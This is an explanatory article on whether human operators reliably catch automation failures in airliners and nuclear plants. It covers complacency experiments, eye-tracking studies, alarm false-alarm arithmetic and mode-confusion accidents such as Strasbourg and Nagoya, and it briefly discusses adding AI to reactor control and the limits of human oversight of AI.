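# Human operators as a safeguard for automated control in nuclear power and aviation

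## The human operator as a safeguard: the argument and its premises

Airliners and nuclear power plants run under automatic control most of the time. An autopilot holds an aircraft on course, and automatic controllers in a reactor plant keep water levels and pressures where they should be, while trained people monitor these systems, ready to take over. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, estimates that automation is used for 90 percent of flight time, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General.

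An *operator* is the person who supervises an automated process and may intervene in it, such as a pilot or a reactor operator. Designers and regulators count on the operator as a safeguard, expecting them to notice when the automation goes wrong and step in. This expectation combines several assumptions, each of which can turn out to be false.

### What the crew does while automation is in charge

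An airline crew normally has two pilots, and at any moment one is the *pilot flying* and the other the *pilot monitoring*. Under the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance for US airlines, the pilot flying remains in control of the aircraft even while the autopilot steers it. Both pilots monitor by comparing the aircraft's actual path and speed with what they expect. They read the instruments and a row of labels showing which autopilot and throttle modes are active. The FAA advises them to keep "mentally flying the aircraft".

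If the aircraft drifts off its path, the pilot monitoring calls out the deviation, then suggests a correction, and as a last resort takes the controls. The pilot flying may also have to *override* the automation, which means stopping, reversing or replacing an automated action or recommendation. In one FAA example, a pilot changes the route in the flight computer and expects a level turn to the right. The aircraft instead rolls left, adds power and pitches up, so the pilot disconnects the autopilot and autothrottle and flies back to the intended path by hand. In another, the aircraft is sinking below its glidepath and losing speed when a wind-shear warning comes on and the guidance switches to escape commands. The pilot does not override the automation in this case. A useful operator has to distinguish situations that require an override from those that don't, sometimes within seconds.

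The *degree of automation* is the share of sensing, analysing, deciding and acting that the machine does. It varies within a single flight. The DOT Office of Inspector General lists four settings. In full auto-flight, the aircraft follows a route the pilots programmed beforehand. In the tactical setting, the pilots dial in each new heading, speed or altitude. In the third, they fly by hand with guidance cues and an automatic throttle, and in the fourth, they fly by hand with everything off.

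As automation does more, pilots depend more on monitoring to maintain their *situation awareness*, which is an operator's knowledge of the system's current state, what it means and what will happen next. An operator who has lost track of the process while automation ran it is *out of the loop*. Small distractions can contribute to this. The FAA describes an airline that required a cabin announcement as its aircraft passed 10,000 feet, then dropped the rule after realising that the announcement occupied one pilot just when new altitude clearances were likely.

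In a nuclear plant the crew is larger. US rules have long required a licensed operator at the controls whenever a reactor is running, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in *Guidance on Being Operator at the Controls of a Nuclear Power Plant* (1976). An NRC training text also lists a shift manager, a unit supervisor, a technical advisor and a non-licensed operator. Roth's *'Finishing the Interface Design'* describes a field study at two Canadian plants, which suggests that operators monitor actively even on a quiet shift. They found ways to suppress indications that changed without meaning anything, to make important readings stand out, and to get information from the panels that the designers had not planned to provide.

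Newer plants may leave less room for operators to act as a safeguard. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), two human factors psychologists at the NRC, expect operators of advanced reactors to perform few manual actions in routine running and to rely on digital displays, without the sounds and vibrations from which earlier operators could tell that something was wrong.

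### The layers of control, and where AI could enter

The crew is one of three layers that control a reactor. Bye, who works at the Halden research project in Norway, describes these layers in *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026) to examine where artificial intelligence could be added. Bye defines the *control loop* as the functions that directly influence the plant's state in real time.

The automatic controller is innermost. A typical one keeps the water in a tank at a set level. It measures the gap between the actual and desired levels and adjusts a valve according to how large the gap is, how much it has built up over time, and how fast it is changing. Bye reports that a chemical industry project successfully trained a machine-learning agent to control a tank that a conventional controller could not handle. Using such an agent in a nuclear plant would require *confinement*, meaning that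 the agent has one job and only a few inputs and outputs. Engineers can then test it for that job, and separate safety systems can limit the damage if it fails.

Those safety systems form the next layer. They shut the reactor down by driving control rods into the core, which takes a few seconds whether the shutdown is triggered automatically or by the operators, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*. Several sensors monitor each dangerous condition, so that one faulty sensor does not cause a needless shutdown. Engineers also use diverse equipment, analogue backups and mathematical checking methods in this layer, and the industry has distrusted even ordinary digital electronics in this role. Bye does not think the layer is ready for AI, with the possible exception of a design in which AI runs beside a conventional system and the safety claim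 rests on the conventional system alone.

The control room crew completes the control loop, and Bye sees the most openings for AI there. AI could filter the many alarms that follow a disturbance, propose a diagnosis or carry out procedures, which is called human-AI teaming. It could also bypass the control room and run the plant, with operators able to interrupt. Bye can imagine that for a reactor on the moon, where the worst case might be tolerable, but expects ordinary plants to keep needing human oversight. One reason is that AI engineers may be content with correct answers 94 percent of the time, while nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. Bye gives no unit for the second figure, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is more than four orders of magnitude. If AI advice is wrong 6 percent of the time, the operators who read it still have to do most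 of the safeguarding.

*Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980), written for NASA, describes a similar nesting in aircraft. A yaw damper suppresses oscillations too fast for a pilot to control, the autopilot holds direction, a navigation system changes the heading, and the pilots make the outermost decisions, such as whether to divert. This scheme has no equivalent of the reactor's shutdown system, because an aircraft has to keep flying while the crew sorts out a fault. Reactor operators also still have a role after shutdown, because the fuel keeps giving off heat. This is why operators at Three Mile Island in 1979 could make the accident worse by throttling back emergency cooling after the automatic shutdown had worked.

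### The safeguard argument

Each of these arrangements has a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person approves, monitors or can override what the automation does. The phrase describes a position. To get from the position to a claim about safety takes an argument, which begins from the fact that automation sometimes fails (researchers dispute what to count as a failure) and adds five premises about what happens then:

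1. The operator notices the fault.
2. The operator understands it well enough to choose a response.
3. The operator is willing to disagree with the machine.
4. The operator can act in time.
5. The operator does not fail for the same reason as the machine.

If all five premises hold, the operator prevents the harm, but the argument fails if any one of them is false. For example, an operator who immediately notices and fully understands a fault still cannot prevent a crash if the aircraft hits the ground before they can act.

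In practice each premise holds with some probability, and the chance of failure grows with each one. Suppose an operator has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at each of four successive steps: noticing a fault, understanding it, being willing to override the automation, and acting in time. The chance of completing all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent.

The last premise is that operator failures are independent of automation failures. Suppose that automation fails on one occasion in 10,000 and that operators in tests miss one fault in 100. Multiplying these rates gives one unhandled failure in a million occasions, but the second rate should be the chance that the operator fails given that the automation has just failed in this particular way. If one bad sensor feeds both the controller and the operator's display, that chance may be close to one, and the operator adds almost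 no protection. According to NRC guidance, a reactor's control system may monitor many of the same parameters as its protection system, and operators decide on manual action from what the instruments show. Systems that share a parameter don't necessarily share a sensor, but the shared parameters suggest where to look for a common cause.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, draw on philosophy, law and psychology to reach a similar list. They argue that overseers are effective if and only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Knowledge covers noticing and understanding. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention, which a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles may lose because nothing happens. Fitting intentions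 are close to willingness to disagree but weaker, since someone can sincerely want to prevent harm and still defer to the machine. Independence is not a separate condition. Someone misled by the machine's own faulty sensor would count as lacking knowledge, which is true but doesn't make clear why a second overseer reading the same display would not help.

### The first doubts

By 1980 it was widely accepted that machines should handle moment-to-moment control while a flexible human supervised and stood by, and that humans are bad at monitoring. Wiener and Curry accepted both ideas but questioned the conclusion designers drew from them, that more automation would remove human error. They acknowledged that automation could improve safety, crediting automatic ground-proximity warnings with a dramatic fall in the number of aircraft flying into terrain. But their accident summaries include counterexamples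 to nearly every premise.

In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami were busy with a landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged. The aircraft descended slowly from 2,000 feet into the ground, although an altitude chime had sounded. In another incident, the autopilot pitched an aircraft sharply down at 500 feet above the ground. The pilot was fully aware of it but reacted so late that only a very low pull-up was possible.

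In 1976, a false stall warning went off as a DC-9 reached take-off speed at Denver. Airspeed and attitude were normal, and both pilots had experienced false stall warnings before, yet they believed this one, aborted the take-off and ran off the end of the runway. Wiener and Curry thought the pilots had little choice.

In the 1979 crash of a Swift Aire flight from Los Angeles, the machine's failure led to the human one, so the two were not independent. The aircraft had a device that detects a dead engine after take-off and turns its propeller blades edge-on to the wind, partly so that a hurried crew will not shut down the wrong engine. A broken hose triggered the device on the right engine, which was healthy. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was also healthy, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific with loss of life. Wiener and Curry chose these accidents as illustrations,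 so the accidents show that the premises can fail, but not how often.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the general case in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which begins with designers who regard operators as unreliable and automate what they can. The operator is left with the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, and is expected to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

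Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots it in both directions. After long enough spent monitoring, an experienced operator performs like an inexperienced one. Wiener and Curry had already quoted an airline training manager who doubled the en-route training of good first officers because eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011 had left them passive. Takeover demands more skill than ordinary running because it happens when something is wrong with the process. The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually run plants may arrive a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to act at once doesn't have that time.

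Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge held that nobody monitoring a source of information where little happens can keep effective visual attention on it for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace this watching, but then someone must notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge called the task of monitoring the computer impossible. Engineers installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than the operator, so the operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is hard to see how it could be good enough to evaluate the results.

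Some of these steps are stronger than others. It is doubtful that the half-hour limit applies to control rooms. Wiener and Curry pointed out that vigilance research mostly tested whether people could detect simple signals such as a light. The operators Roth studied also kept themselves active by treating monitoring as problem-solving. The impossibility claim does not depend on experiments, but it applies only where the operator could not have judged the outcome unaided. For example, a pilot who asked for a right turn and gets a left one can see the error without being better at calculation than the autopilot.

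Bainbridge would make shutdown automatic where it is simple and inexpensive. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge argued that they should not build the process. Bainbridge still saw a role for operators in slower failures, but warned that the most successful automation may need the most spending on operator training, because its operators get the least practice.

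### When the automation is a learned model

Bainbridge had in mind computers that follow specified rules. Engineers can list what such a controller will do for each input, along with many of the ways it can go wrong, such as a stuck sensor or a mistyped value. A learned model gets its behaviour from training data, so there are no written rules from which to work out the inputs on which it will err. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that AI systems are opaque and probabilistic, that some act on their own over many steps, and that their accuracy can drift after deployment. Bye distinguishes conventional machine-learning algorithms, which can, to an extent, be shown to give the same output for the same input, from large language models, which can invent things. Repeatability helps with testing, although a model can give the same wrong output every time.

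All this makes faults harder to notice and understand. A jammed valve usually produces an odd reading, but a language model's mistaken diagnosis can read just like a correct one. Training cannot cover failures that nobody has listed, and the FAA concedes that pilots cannot train for every malfunction even of today's automation. Overseers without a list of likely errors may resort to redoing the work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

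The second change is in relative competence. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that developers build many AI systems to outperform human experts, then rely on people with those same human limits to oversee them. If a model gets a yes-or-no decision right 99 percent of the time and the operator 90 percent, with independent errors, they will disagree on about 11 cases in 100, and the model will be right in eleven of every twelve disagreements. An operator who overrode the model each time would introduce eleven errors for every one corrected, and an operator who learned from experience to defer would leave the model's error in the twelfth case uncorrected. Overriding helps only if the operator has evidence that the model lacks, or knows which kinds of cases it handles poorly.

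Bye doubts that AI will add failure modes beyond those automation already introduced, because the analysis depends on the human's role in relation to the technology, not on how engineers implemented it. This is plausible for a confined controller backed by a conventional shutdown system. It is less plausible for an AI that both filters the alarms and proposes the diagnosis, because a crew that checks the diagnosis against the filtered alarms is checking the AI against its own output.

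## Complacency: why operators miss rare failures

The argument that operators are a safeguard assumes that they notice faults, but accident investigators often conclude that the crew did not. In 1994 the International Civil Aviation Organization reviewed 24 accidents in which crews had flown controllable aircraft into the ground, and found that half of the crews had not monitored properly, according to *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a report for the FAA. A common explanation for such lapses is *complacency*, which means checking an automated system less often than its real chance of failure warrants.

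Older definitions described complacency as a state of mind. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, quotes one that refers to "a low index of suspicion" and another that refers to self-satisfaction based on an unjustified belief that all is well. A definition based on checking is easier to test, because researchers can count how often a pilot in a simulator looks at an instrument, but nobody can measure a pilot's suspicion after a crash.

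Even operators who don't overrate the machine can miss failures because they are tired or because their attention fades during a watch. Tired operators do worse at everything, including manual work. Mumaw and Billman note in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that performance can drop after as little as 15 minutes of sustained attention, half of Bainbridge's figure. The psychologists Casner and Schooler had 16 airline pilots monitor a simulated routine flight under heavy automation. In the UCSB news article *Mission Impossible?*, Schooler says that uninterrupted watching drained the pilots, that interruptions relieved the monotony but caused other lapses, and that the pilots' minds wandered even when they were neither drained nor interrupted.

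Justified trust can also look like complacency. An operator may rarely check a very reliable system because other tasks need the attention more. This is sensible, but the operator will still occasionally miss a failure.

### The 1993 experiment

The best-known evidence for complacency comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Across two experiments, 40 people ran a flight simulation on a PC in four 30-minute sessions. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred and managed the fuel in the aircraft's tanks, while automation monitored a set of gauges.

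*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail what appears to be the first of these experiments, which tested 24 adults aged 19 to 43. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, the pointer on one of four gauges shifted away from its normal centre. Usually the automation detected the fault, lit a red warning and fixed it within four seconds. When it failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault cleared itself.

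For half of the participants, the automation caught the same number of the 16 faults in every block, either 14 (87.5 percent) or 9 (56.25 percent), leaving the participant two or seven to find. For the other half, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Everyone knew that the automation was imperfect and that they had to supervise it, but the experimenters also told them to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks.

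The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all eleven later blocks. The variable-reliability group soon detected more than 80 percent of the faults that the automation missed, while the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off, so participants had to handle all 16 faults in each block themselves. The constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up with the other group.

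Fatigue and time on watch cannot explain this gap, because both groups did the same work for the same length of time. The faults were not hard to see either. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that participants who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, whatever the automation's reliability. The problem appeared when other work competed for participants' attention.

Participants whose automation missed seven faults in every block did no better than those whose automation missed two, which is odd because people have ample reason to keep checking a machine that fails every minute or two. The 1992 report explains this with psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it and have no reason to revise that view if the device behaves consistently. Alternatively, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference,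 since 24 people across four reliability schedules is about six per schedule.

Prinzel describes a 1997 replication in which participants with constant automation still missed failures, even though the experimenters had moved the gauges to the centre of the screen. In 1989, however, Thackray and Touchstone had given people a simulated air traffic control task with an automated aid that failed twice in two hours. The participants responded slowly to the first failure but faster to the second, when complacency should have made them slower. Parasuraman and his co-authors attributed this to the short session and to the participants having only one task.

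### What would count as looking too rarely

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers were inferring complacency from missed failures alone. In a passage that appears in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, they write that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They argue that even an ideal observer with several things to watch will miss some signals, so a missed failure is evidence of complacency only if the operator looked less often than that observer would have.

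Faults in the gauge experiment lasted ten seconds, so a participant who glanced at the gauges every 40 seconds, and spent the rest of the time on the joystick and the fuel, would catch about one in four. Whether 40 seconds is too long depends on how bad a missed fault is compared with a drifting target or an unbalanced tank. The instructions that Parasuraman and his colleagues describe don't settle that, and they steered participants towards the other two tasks. The experimenters also recorded key presses but not where participants looked. So the experiment does not meet Moray and Inagaki's test.

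The experiment still gives some reason to suspect a real lapse. Participants with constant low reliability had seven failures to find in each block, while those with variable reliability had four or five on average. The constant-low-reliability group had more reason to look but detected a smaller share of the failures, so either it looked too seldom or the variable-reliability group looked too often.

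*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* sets the benchmark that Moray and Inagaki asked for. It scores the efficiency of each way of dividing attention in a simulation of this kind and derives the best one, which is the same however reliable the automation is. In existing data, participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently. But they became more efficient as the experiment went on, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. They therefore monitored poorly for some other reason, perhaps because they were still learning how to juggle the tasks.

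Outside the laboratory, a checklist sometimes supplies the missing standard for how often a crew must check something. In August 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed on take-off from Detroit, killing 154 people. According to Prinzel, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the accident to the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist, which would have made them confirm that the flaps and slats on the wings were out. The warning system that should have alerted them did not work. The crew plainly checked less than they should have. Prinzel attributes this partly to complacent reliance on automation, which is possible but can't be established from the skipped checklist alone.

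### What eye tracking found in airline simulators

Eye tracking records where people look, which the gauge experiment did not. The most cited eye-tracking study is by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007). *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes its design. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines, half of them captains, each flew a one-hour simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with an experimenter as the other pilot. The researchers planted problems, such as false labels for the active autopilot mode, to see whether the pilots would notice.

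Pilots watched basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than the mode labels. Even looking at the labels often did not help. In one test that Mumaw and Billman describe, the aircraft was cruising in a mode that would not start its descent at the planned point. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode before that point. Nine of the other 16 had looked directly at the label for the wrong mode and done nothing.

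Complacency in the sense of checking too seldom can therefore explain at most seven of the 16 failures, because the other nine pilots did check. Mumaw and Billman suggest that these nine either did not register which mode the label showed or did not know how that mode behaves. They give a similar example from the Spanair flight 5022 accident, in which a visual check of the flaps before take-off did not reveal the wrong setting. The crew at Detroit had not made the check, but an investigator who saw only the two crashes could easily describe both as poor monitoring.

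A second pilot should catch some of what the first one misses, but less if both look at the same instruments at the same time. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews, with the pilots swapping roles between flights. Jarvis concluded that this overlap may explain the monitoring that investigators call inadequate. If each pilot looks away from an instrument 10% of the time, both will be looking away 1% of the time if they do so independently, and 10% of the time if they always do so together.

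Accident reviews also suggest that attention matters, though they are weaker evidence. A US industry safety team analysed 18 events in which crews lost track of what their aircraft was doing. Mumaw and Billman report that in every one, the crew's attention had moved away from the flight path beforehand, sometimes by choice, as when a pilot was doing paperwork. But pilots also do paperwork on many flights that end safely, and a review of accidents cannot show how often. Sarter concedes in a 2024 report that researchers still have limited data on how pilots divide their attention between displays and have not established what effective scanning looks like. A finding of "inadequate monitoring" is therefore mostly a judgement that investigators make once they know what the crew missed.

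### Manual and automated flight compared

Evidence is mixed on whether automation makes people slower to notice faults. In simple laboratory tasks, people who steer a moving target detect a change in its behaviour faster than people who watch it. But in simulators of large jets, passive monitors detected deviations in heading and pitch sooner than the people flying, possibly because flying took up so much of the pilots' attention. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) reviews these studies and adds a new experiment.

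Twenty airline pilots flew a light twin-engine aircraft in a moving simulator. In one scenario an engine gradually lost power, and in another ice built up and pushed the nose upwards. Each pilot flew both scenarios by hand and on autopilot. Pilots took just over 20 seconds on average to notice the engine failure, whether they were flying by hand or on autopilot. They noticed the ice after about 70 seconds by hand and 78 seconds on autopilot, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058). Eight pilots noticed the ice only when the aircraft began to stall while flying on autopilot, compared with two while flying by hand.

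The cues that pilots reported help explain the mixed result. With the autopilot on, most pilots spotted the engine failure from an engine gauge, which suggests they had attention to spare for secondary instruments. The ice produced no obvious sign on the displays. The autopilot corrected for it, and the only early clue was the control column moving by itself. Two of the 13 pilots with a hand on the column noticed the ice only at the stall, compared with six of the seven without. Pilots holding the column detected the ice 23 seconds earlier on average. Many newer aircraft have controls that do not move with the autopilot, which removes this cue. Two pilots flying by hand also noticed the ice late, and they seem to have been correcting for it without realising.

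This experiment provides little evidence about complacency, because the faults were not rare. Something was wrong on six of the eight flights, and the pilots had been told to call out anything unusual. The experiment isolates *masking*, in which an autopilot hides a fault by compensating for it. Van den Eijkel (2023), in *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight*, gives two cases. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine. The crew knew about the engine, but the autopilot's steering hid how close they were to losing control. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell 30,000 feet before they recovered. In 2021 the left thrust lever of a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737 moved back during a right turn, and once the autopilot could no longer hold the turn, the aircraft began rolling slowly to the left. The crew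 did not notice until a warning sounded, then misread which way they were banking and steered further left. Everyone on board died. Looking at the instruments more often would have helped in the second case, but a working autopilot had removed the clues that might have prompted the crew to look.

There is little evidence of this kind from reactor crews. Field studies such as Roth's cannot measure a miss rate, since nobody introduces faults into a running reactor to test the crew. The results from aviation may not apply well to reactors. A reactor crew has more people to notice a problem, and usually more time, since the water level in a large tank usually takes longer to go wrong than the ten seconds Parasuraman's participants had. But a control room has far more to watch than four gauges, so its crew depends heavily on alarms.

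### Why crews learn to discount alarms

With an alarm, the operator doesn't have to check constantly, but alarms are sometimes wrong. Researchers classify an alarm's results using terms from signal detection theory. A *hit* is an alert during a fault, a *miss* is a fault with no alert, and a *false alarm* is an alert when nothing is wrong.

An alert that is accurate by most standards can still give mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose an alert catches 99 percent of faults and gives a false alarm on only 1 percent of checks where there is no fault, and that one check in 10,000 involves a real fault. A million checks will then include 100 faults and 999,900 checks without one. The alert will catch 99 faults, miss one and give 9,999 false alarms, so only about one in 100 of its 10,098 alerts will be right.

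A crew that investigates every alert will check about 102 alerts for each fault it finds. At two minutes each, that is nearly three and a half hours of work per fault, some of it when the crew has other things to do. A crew member who assumes that every alert is false will be right 99 times out of 100, and everyday experience will reinforce the habit. However, that crew member will also dismiss every real fault the alarm detects. Discounting alerts is understandable given what the crew has seen, but it means that an alarm that detects 99 percent of faults may contribute very little to safety.

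Designers can reduce the number of false alarms. If only one in 10,000 checks of fault-free equipment set off the alert, about half of all alerts would be real. The easiest way to achieve this is to make the alert less sensitive, but that causes more misses or later warnings. Another option is to check a second instrument. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, a fault indicated by both also has about a 50% chance of being real. Designers can also build alarms that show how likely a fault is.

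Crews don't always discount alarms, even when experience would justify it. The DC-9 pilots at Denver, for example, believed a false stall warning. Ignoring a real stall warning can be fatal, so a pilot may reasonably act on one that is probably false. A crew that doesn't respond to an alarm hasn't necessarily disbelieved it, either. Mumaw and Billman describe accidents in which a disoriented pilot kept pushing the nose down while an automatic voice called out "terrain", sometimes for as long as ten seconds. They think these pilots had become so fixed on one understanding of the situation that they no longer heard the warning.

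### Whether exposure and training help

In the gauge experiment, changes in the automation's behaviour seem to have helped participants stay alert. Frequent failures were not enough, since participants whose automation had constant low reliability faced more failures than the variable-reliability group and still missed a larger share. No airline would make its autopilots behave inconsistently to keep pilots attentive, but an instructor could vary the failures in a simulator.

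How long the benefit would last is uncertain. Prinzel's review of research on trust reports that operators trust automation less after a malfunction, then regain their trust if nothing else goes wrong. If operators check automation less as their trust returns, the effect of a simulator session will fade over months of uneventful flying. Prinzel also finds that operators who are confident in their own monitoring are less prone to complacency, but that this confidence limits how they manage their workload and increases other lapses of awareness.

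Another proposal is to hand tasks back to the operator at intervals. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, 18 participants had one of three tasks automated in alternating ten-minute blocks. They returned to manual control with no lasting loss of performance. But when the experimenters asked them afterwards about small errors planted in the automation, participants recalled at most half, and only a quarter in the fuel task. They were reporting from memory, so they may have noticed more at the time.

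Airlines are also considering eye tracking to train pilots to scan their instruments better. Sarter considers it promising but notes that existing guidance mostly describes what pilots should achieve, not how to achieve it. Training pilots to look at the right place more often would address only part of the problem, because nine of the Boeing 747 pilots did look at the right place and their aircraft still would not have started descending on time.

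## Automation surprise and mode confusion

The safeguard argument also assumes that operators who look at the right instrument, as nine of the Boeing 747 pilots did, understand what they see well enough to choose a response. To do that, they need to know what the machine is doing and what it will do next.

An *automation surprise* occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. *Mode confusion* is a mistaken belief about which operating mode an automatic system is in. Mode confusion often leads to a surprise, but a pilot who knows the mode can still be surprised if a sensor fails or the mode behaves in a way the pilot never learned.

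Startle, unlike mode confusion, is an involuntary reaction to something sudden, such as a loud bang. *Recovery from startle and surprise* describes startle and surprise as cognitive-emotional responses that can temporarily impair a pilot's performance. A pilot can be startled by a lightning strike while understanding the autopilot perfectly, or be confused about the mode while staying quite calm.

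### One number, two descents

An autopilot mode determines which quantity the autopilot controls, such as heading, altitude or rate of descent, and which of the aircraft's controls it uses. *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* (Albano, Fregnani and de Andrade, 2022) describes three ways modes change. A pilot can select a mode directly. The pilot can also arm a mode in advance, so that the autopilot switches to it when the aircraft meets some condition, such as crossing the radio beam that leads down to the runway. The system can also change modes without pilot action, for example to stop the aircraft from flying too fast.

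On the original Airbus A320, pilots entered a descent value with one knob, and a separate push-button determined whether the autopilot used it as an angle or a rate. The display showed "-32" for both a descent at 3.2 degrees and one at 3,200 feet per minute. Only a short label, FPA (flight path angle) or VS (vertical speed), distinguished the two.

The rate of descent at a fixed angle is the ground speed multiplied by the tangent of the angle. At 140 knots, or about 14,200 feet per minute, an aircraft descending at 3.2 degrees loses just under 800 feet per minute. From 3,000 feet above the ground, it would reach the ground in nearly four minutes in the first mode and in 56 seconds in the second.

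This mistake is the suspected cause of an A320 crash near Strasbourg in January 1992, which killed more than 80 people. *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) reports that the approach called for a descent of about 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet per minute and hit high ground about 47 seconds later. Crews had made the same mistake near Gatwick in 1988 and San Diego in 1990 but recovered. A ground-proximity warning alerted the Gatwick crew, but the Strasbourg aircraft had no such device. A later retrofit made the A320 display show descent rates with four digits.

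Johnson and Pritchett recreated the error in a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Twelve airline pilots flew a series of approaches, calling out the descent angle they wanted while an experimenter, acting as co-pilot, entered it. On the fourth approach, the experimenter selected vertical speed mode instead. One pilot saw the problem at once and asked for the right mode. Another took over by hand after losing about 1,500 feet. Six took over only at about 500 feet above the ground, too late to be sure of avoiding a crash, and four never acted.

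Johnson and Pritchett write in their summary that ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the high descent rate before the aircraft had strayed significantly from the glide path. All 12 did comment on the descent rate during the approach, but only one worked out that the autopilot was in the wrong mode. Some asked for speed brakes or a slightly shallower angle. Many hesitated because they were confused, or because they believed the aircraft had to descend that fast to hold the angle they had requested.

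A trained A320 crew would probably fail less often than the pilots in the experiment did. None of those pilots had flown an A320 or flown with a head-up display, a glass screen in front of the pilot, which in this experiment showed flight data but not the mode. The briefing had encouraged them to concentrate on finding the runway. The co-pilot had made the error deliberately, whereas one in a real cockpit might have pointed it out.

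Most of the pilots who took over still did not know the cause. They meant to steady the aircraft first and diagnose the problem afterwards, which suggests that an operator can sometimes respond correctly with very little understanding. This works only if taking over disengages the automation. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes a crash at Nagoya in April 1994 in which it did not. The co-pilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally engaged the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilots kept pushing the nose down to land while the autopilot trimmed it up, and on that aircraft pushing against the autopilot did not override it. The aircraft pitched up almost vertically, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

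### How surprises begin, and who notices

In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) draw on their surveys and simulator studies of airline pilots to find that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide: the automation acts without being instructed to immediately beforehand, the operator does not fully understand how it works, and the displays give weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Crews generally discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, such as when it flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and rarely from the displays. By then they may have little time to recover.

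The Airbus A320 has more autonomous automation than earlier airliners. In full simulated flights, A320 pilots still made mode errors and were surprised by the automation. There also seemed to be more situations in which pilots might intervene late or not at all, perhaps because the automation did more by itself.

The vertical navigation system on the Boeing 737 shows how the three conditions can combine. Before the descent, the flight computer calculates a path from the expected winds. If the tailwind is stronger than expected, the aircraft has to gain speed to stay on the path. The system allows this up to a limit, and lets the aircraft drift up to 150 feet above the path. If that is not enough, it switches from "VNAV PTH", which follows the path, to "VNAV SPD", which abandons the path to control the speed. Albano and colleagues report that flight manuals do not clearly describe the logic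 of these transitions and that the computer's messages appear only afterwards. The pilots then have to slow the aircraft and return it to the path, often just before landing.

Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched the reports that US airline crews submitted to a voluntary safety database in 2012. They retrieved 558 reports that mentioned automation, of which 234 described a surprise. They could identify the trigger in 213 of these. Of those 213 surprises, pilots' errors in operating the automation led to 140, or 66 percent, and technical systems apparently triggered 24 percent.

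However, pilots made only 28 percent of these errors unprompted. In 73 of the 140 cases, they were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control, for example by entering a new route into the flight computer. More than half of all surprises came during arrival and approach, when controllers often change the plan. Trippe and Mauro therefore suggest reorganising arrival procedures as well as improving training and displays. If controllers made fewer late changes, pilots would have fewer chances to make these errors.

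In 149 of the 234 cases, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed, which fits Woods and Sarter's account. Pilots were the first to notice in 78 percent of cases, and air traffic controllers noticed first or at the same time in 20 percent. But when the aircraft was off course, controllers noticed first in 63 percent of cases. A pilot who has entered the wrong route may see the aircraft following it exactly, while a controller can see that the aircraft is in the wrong place.

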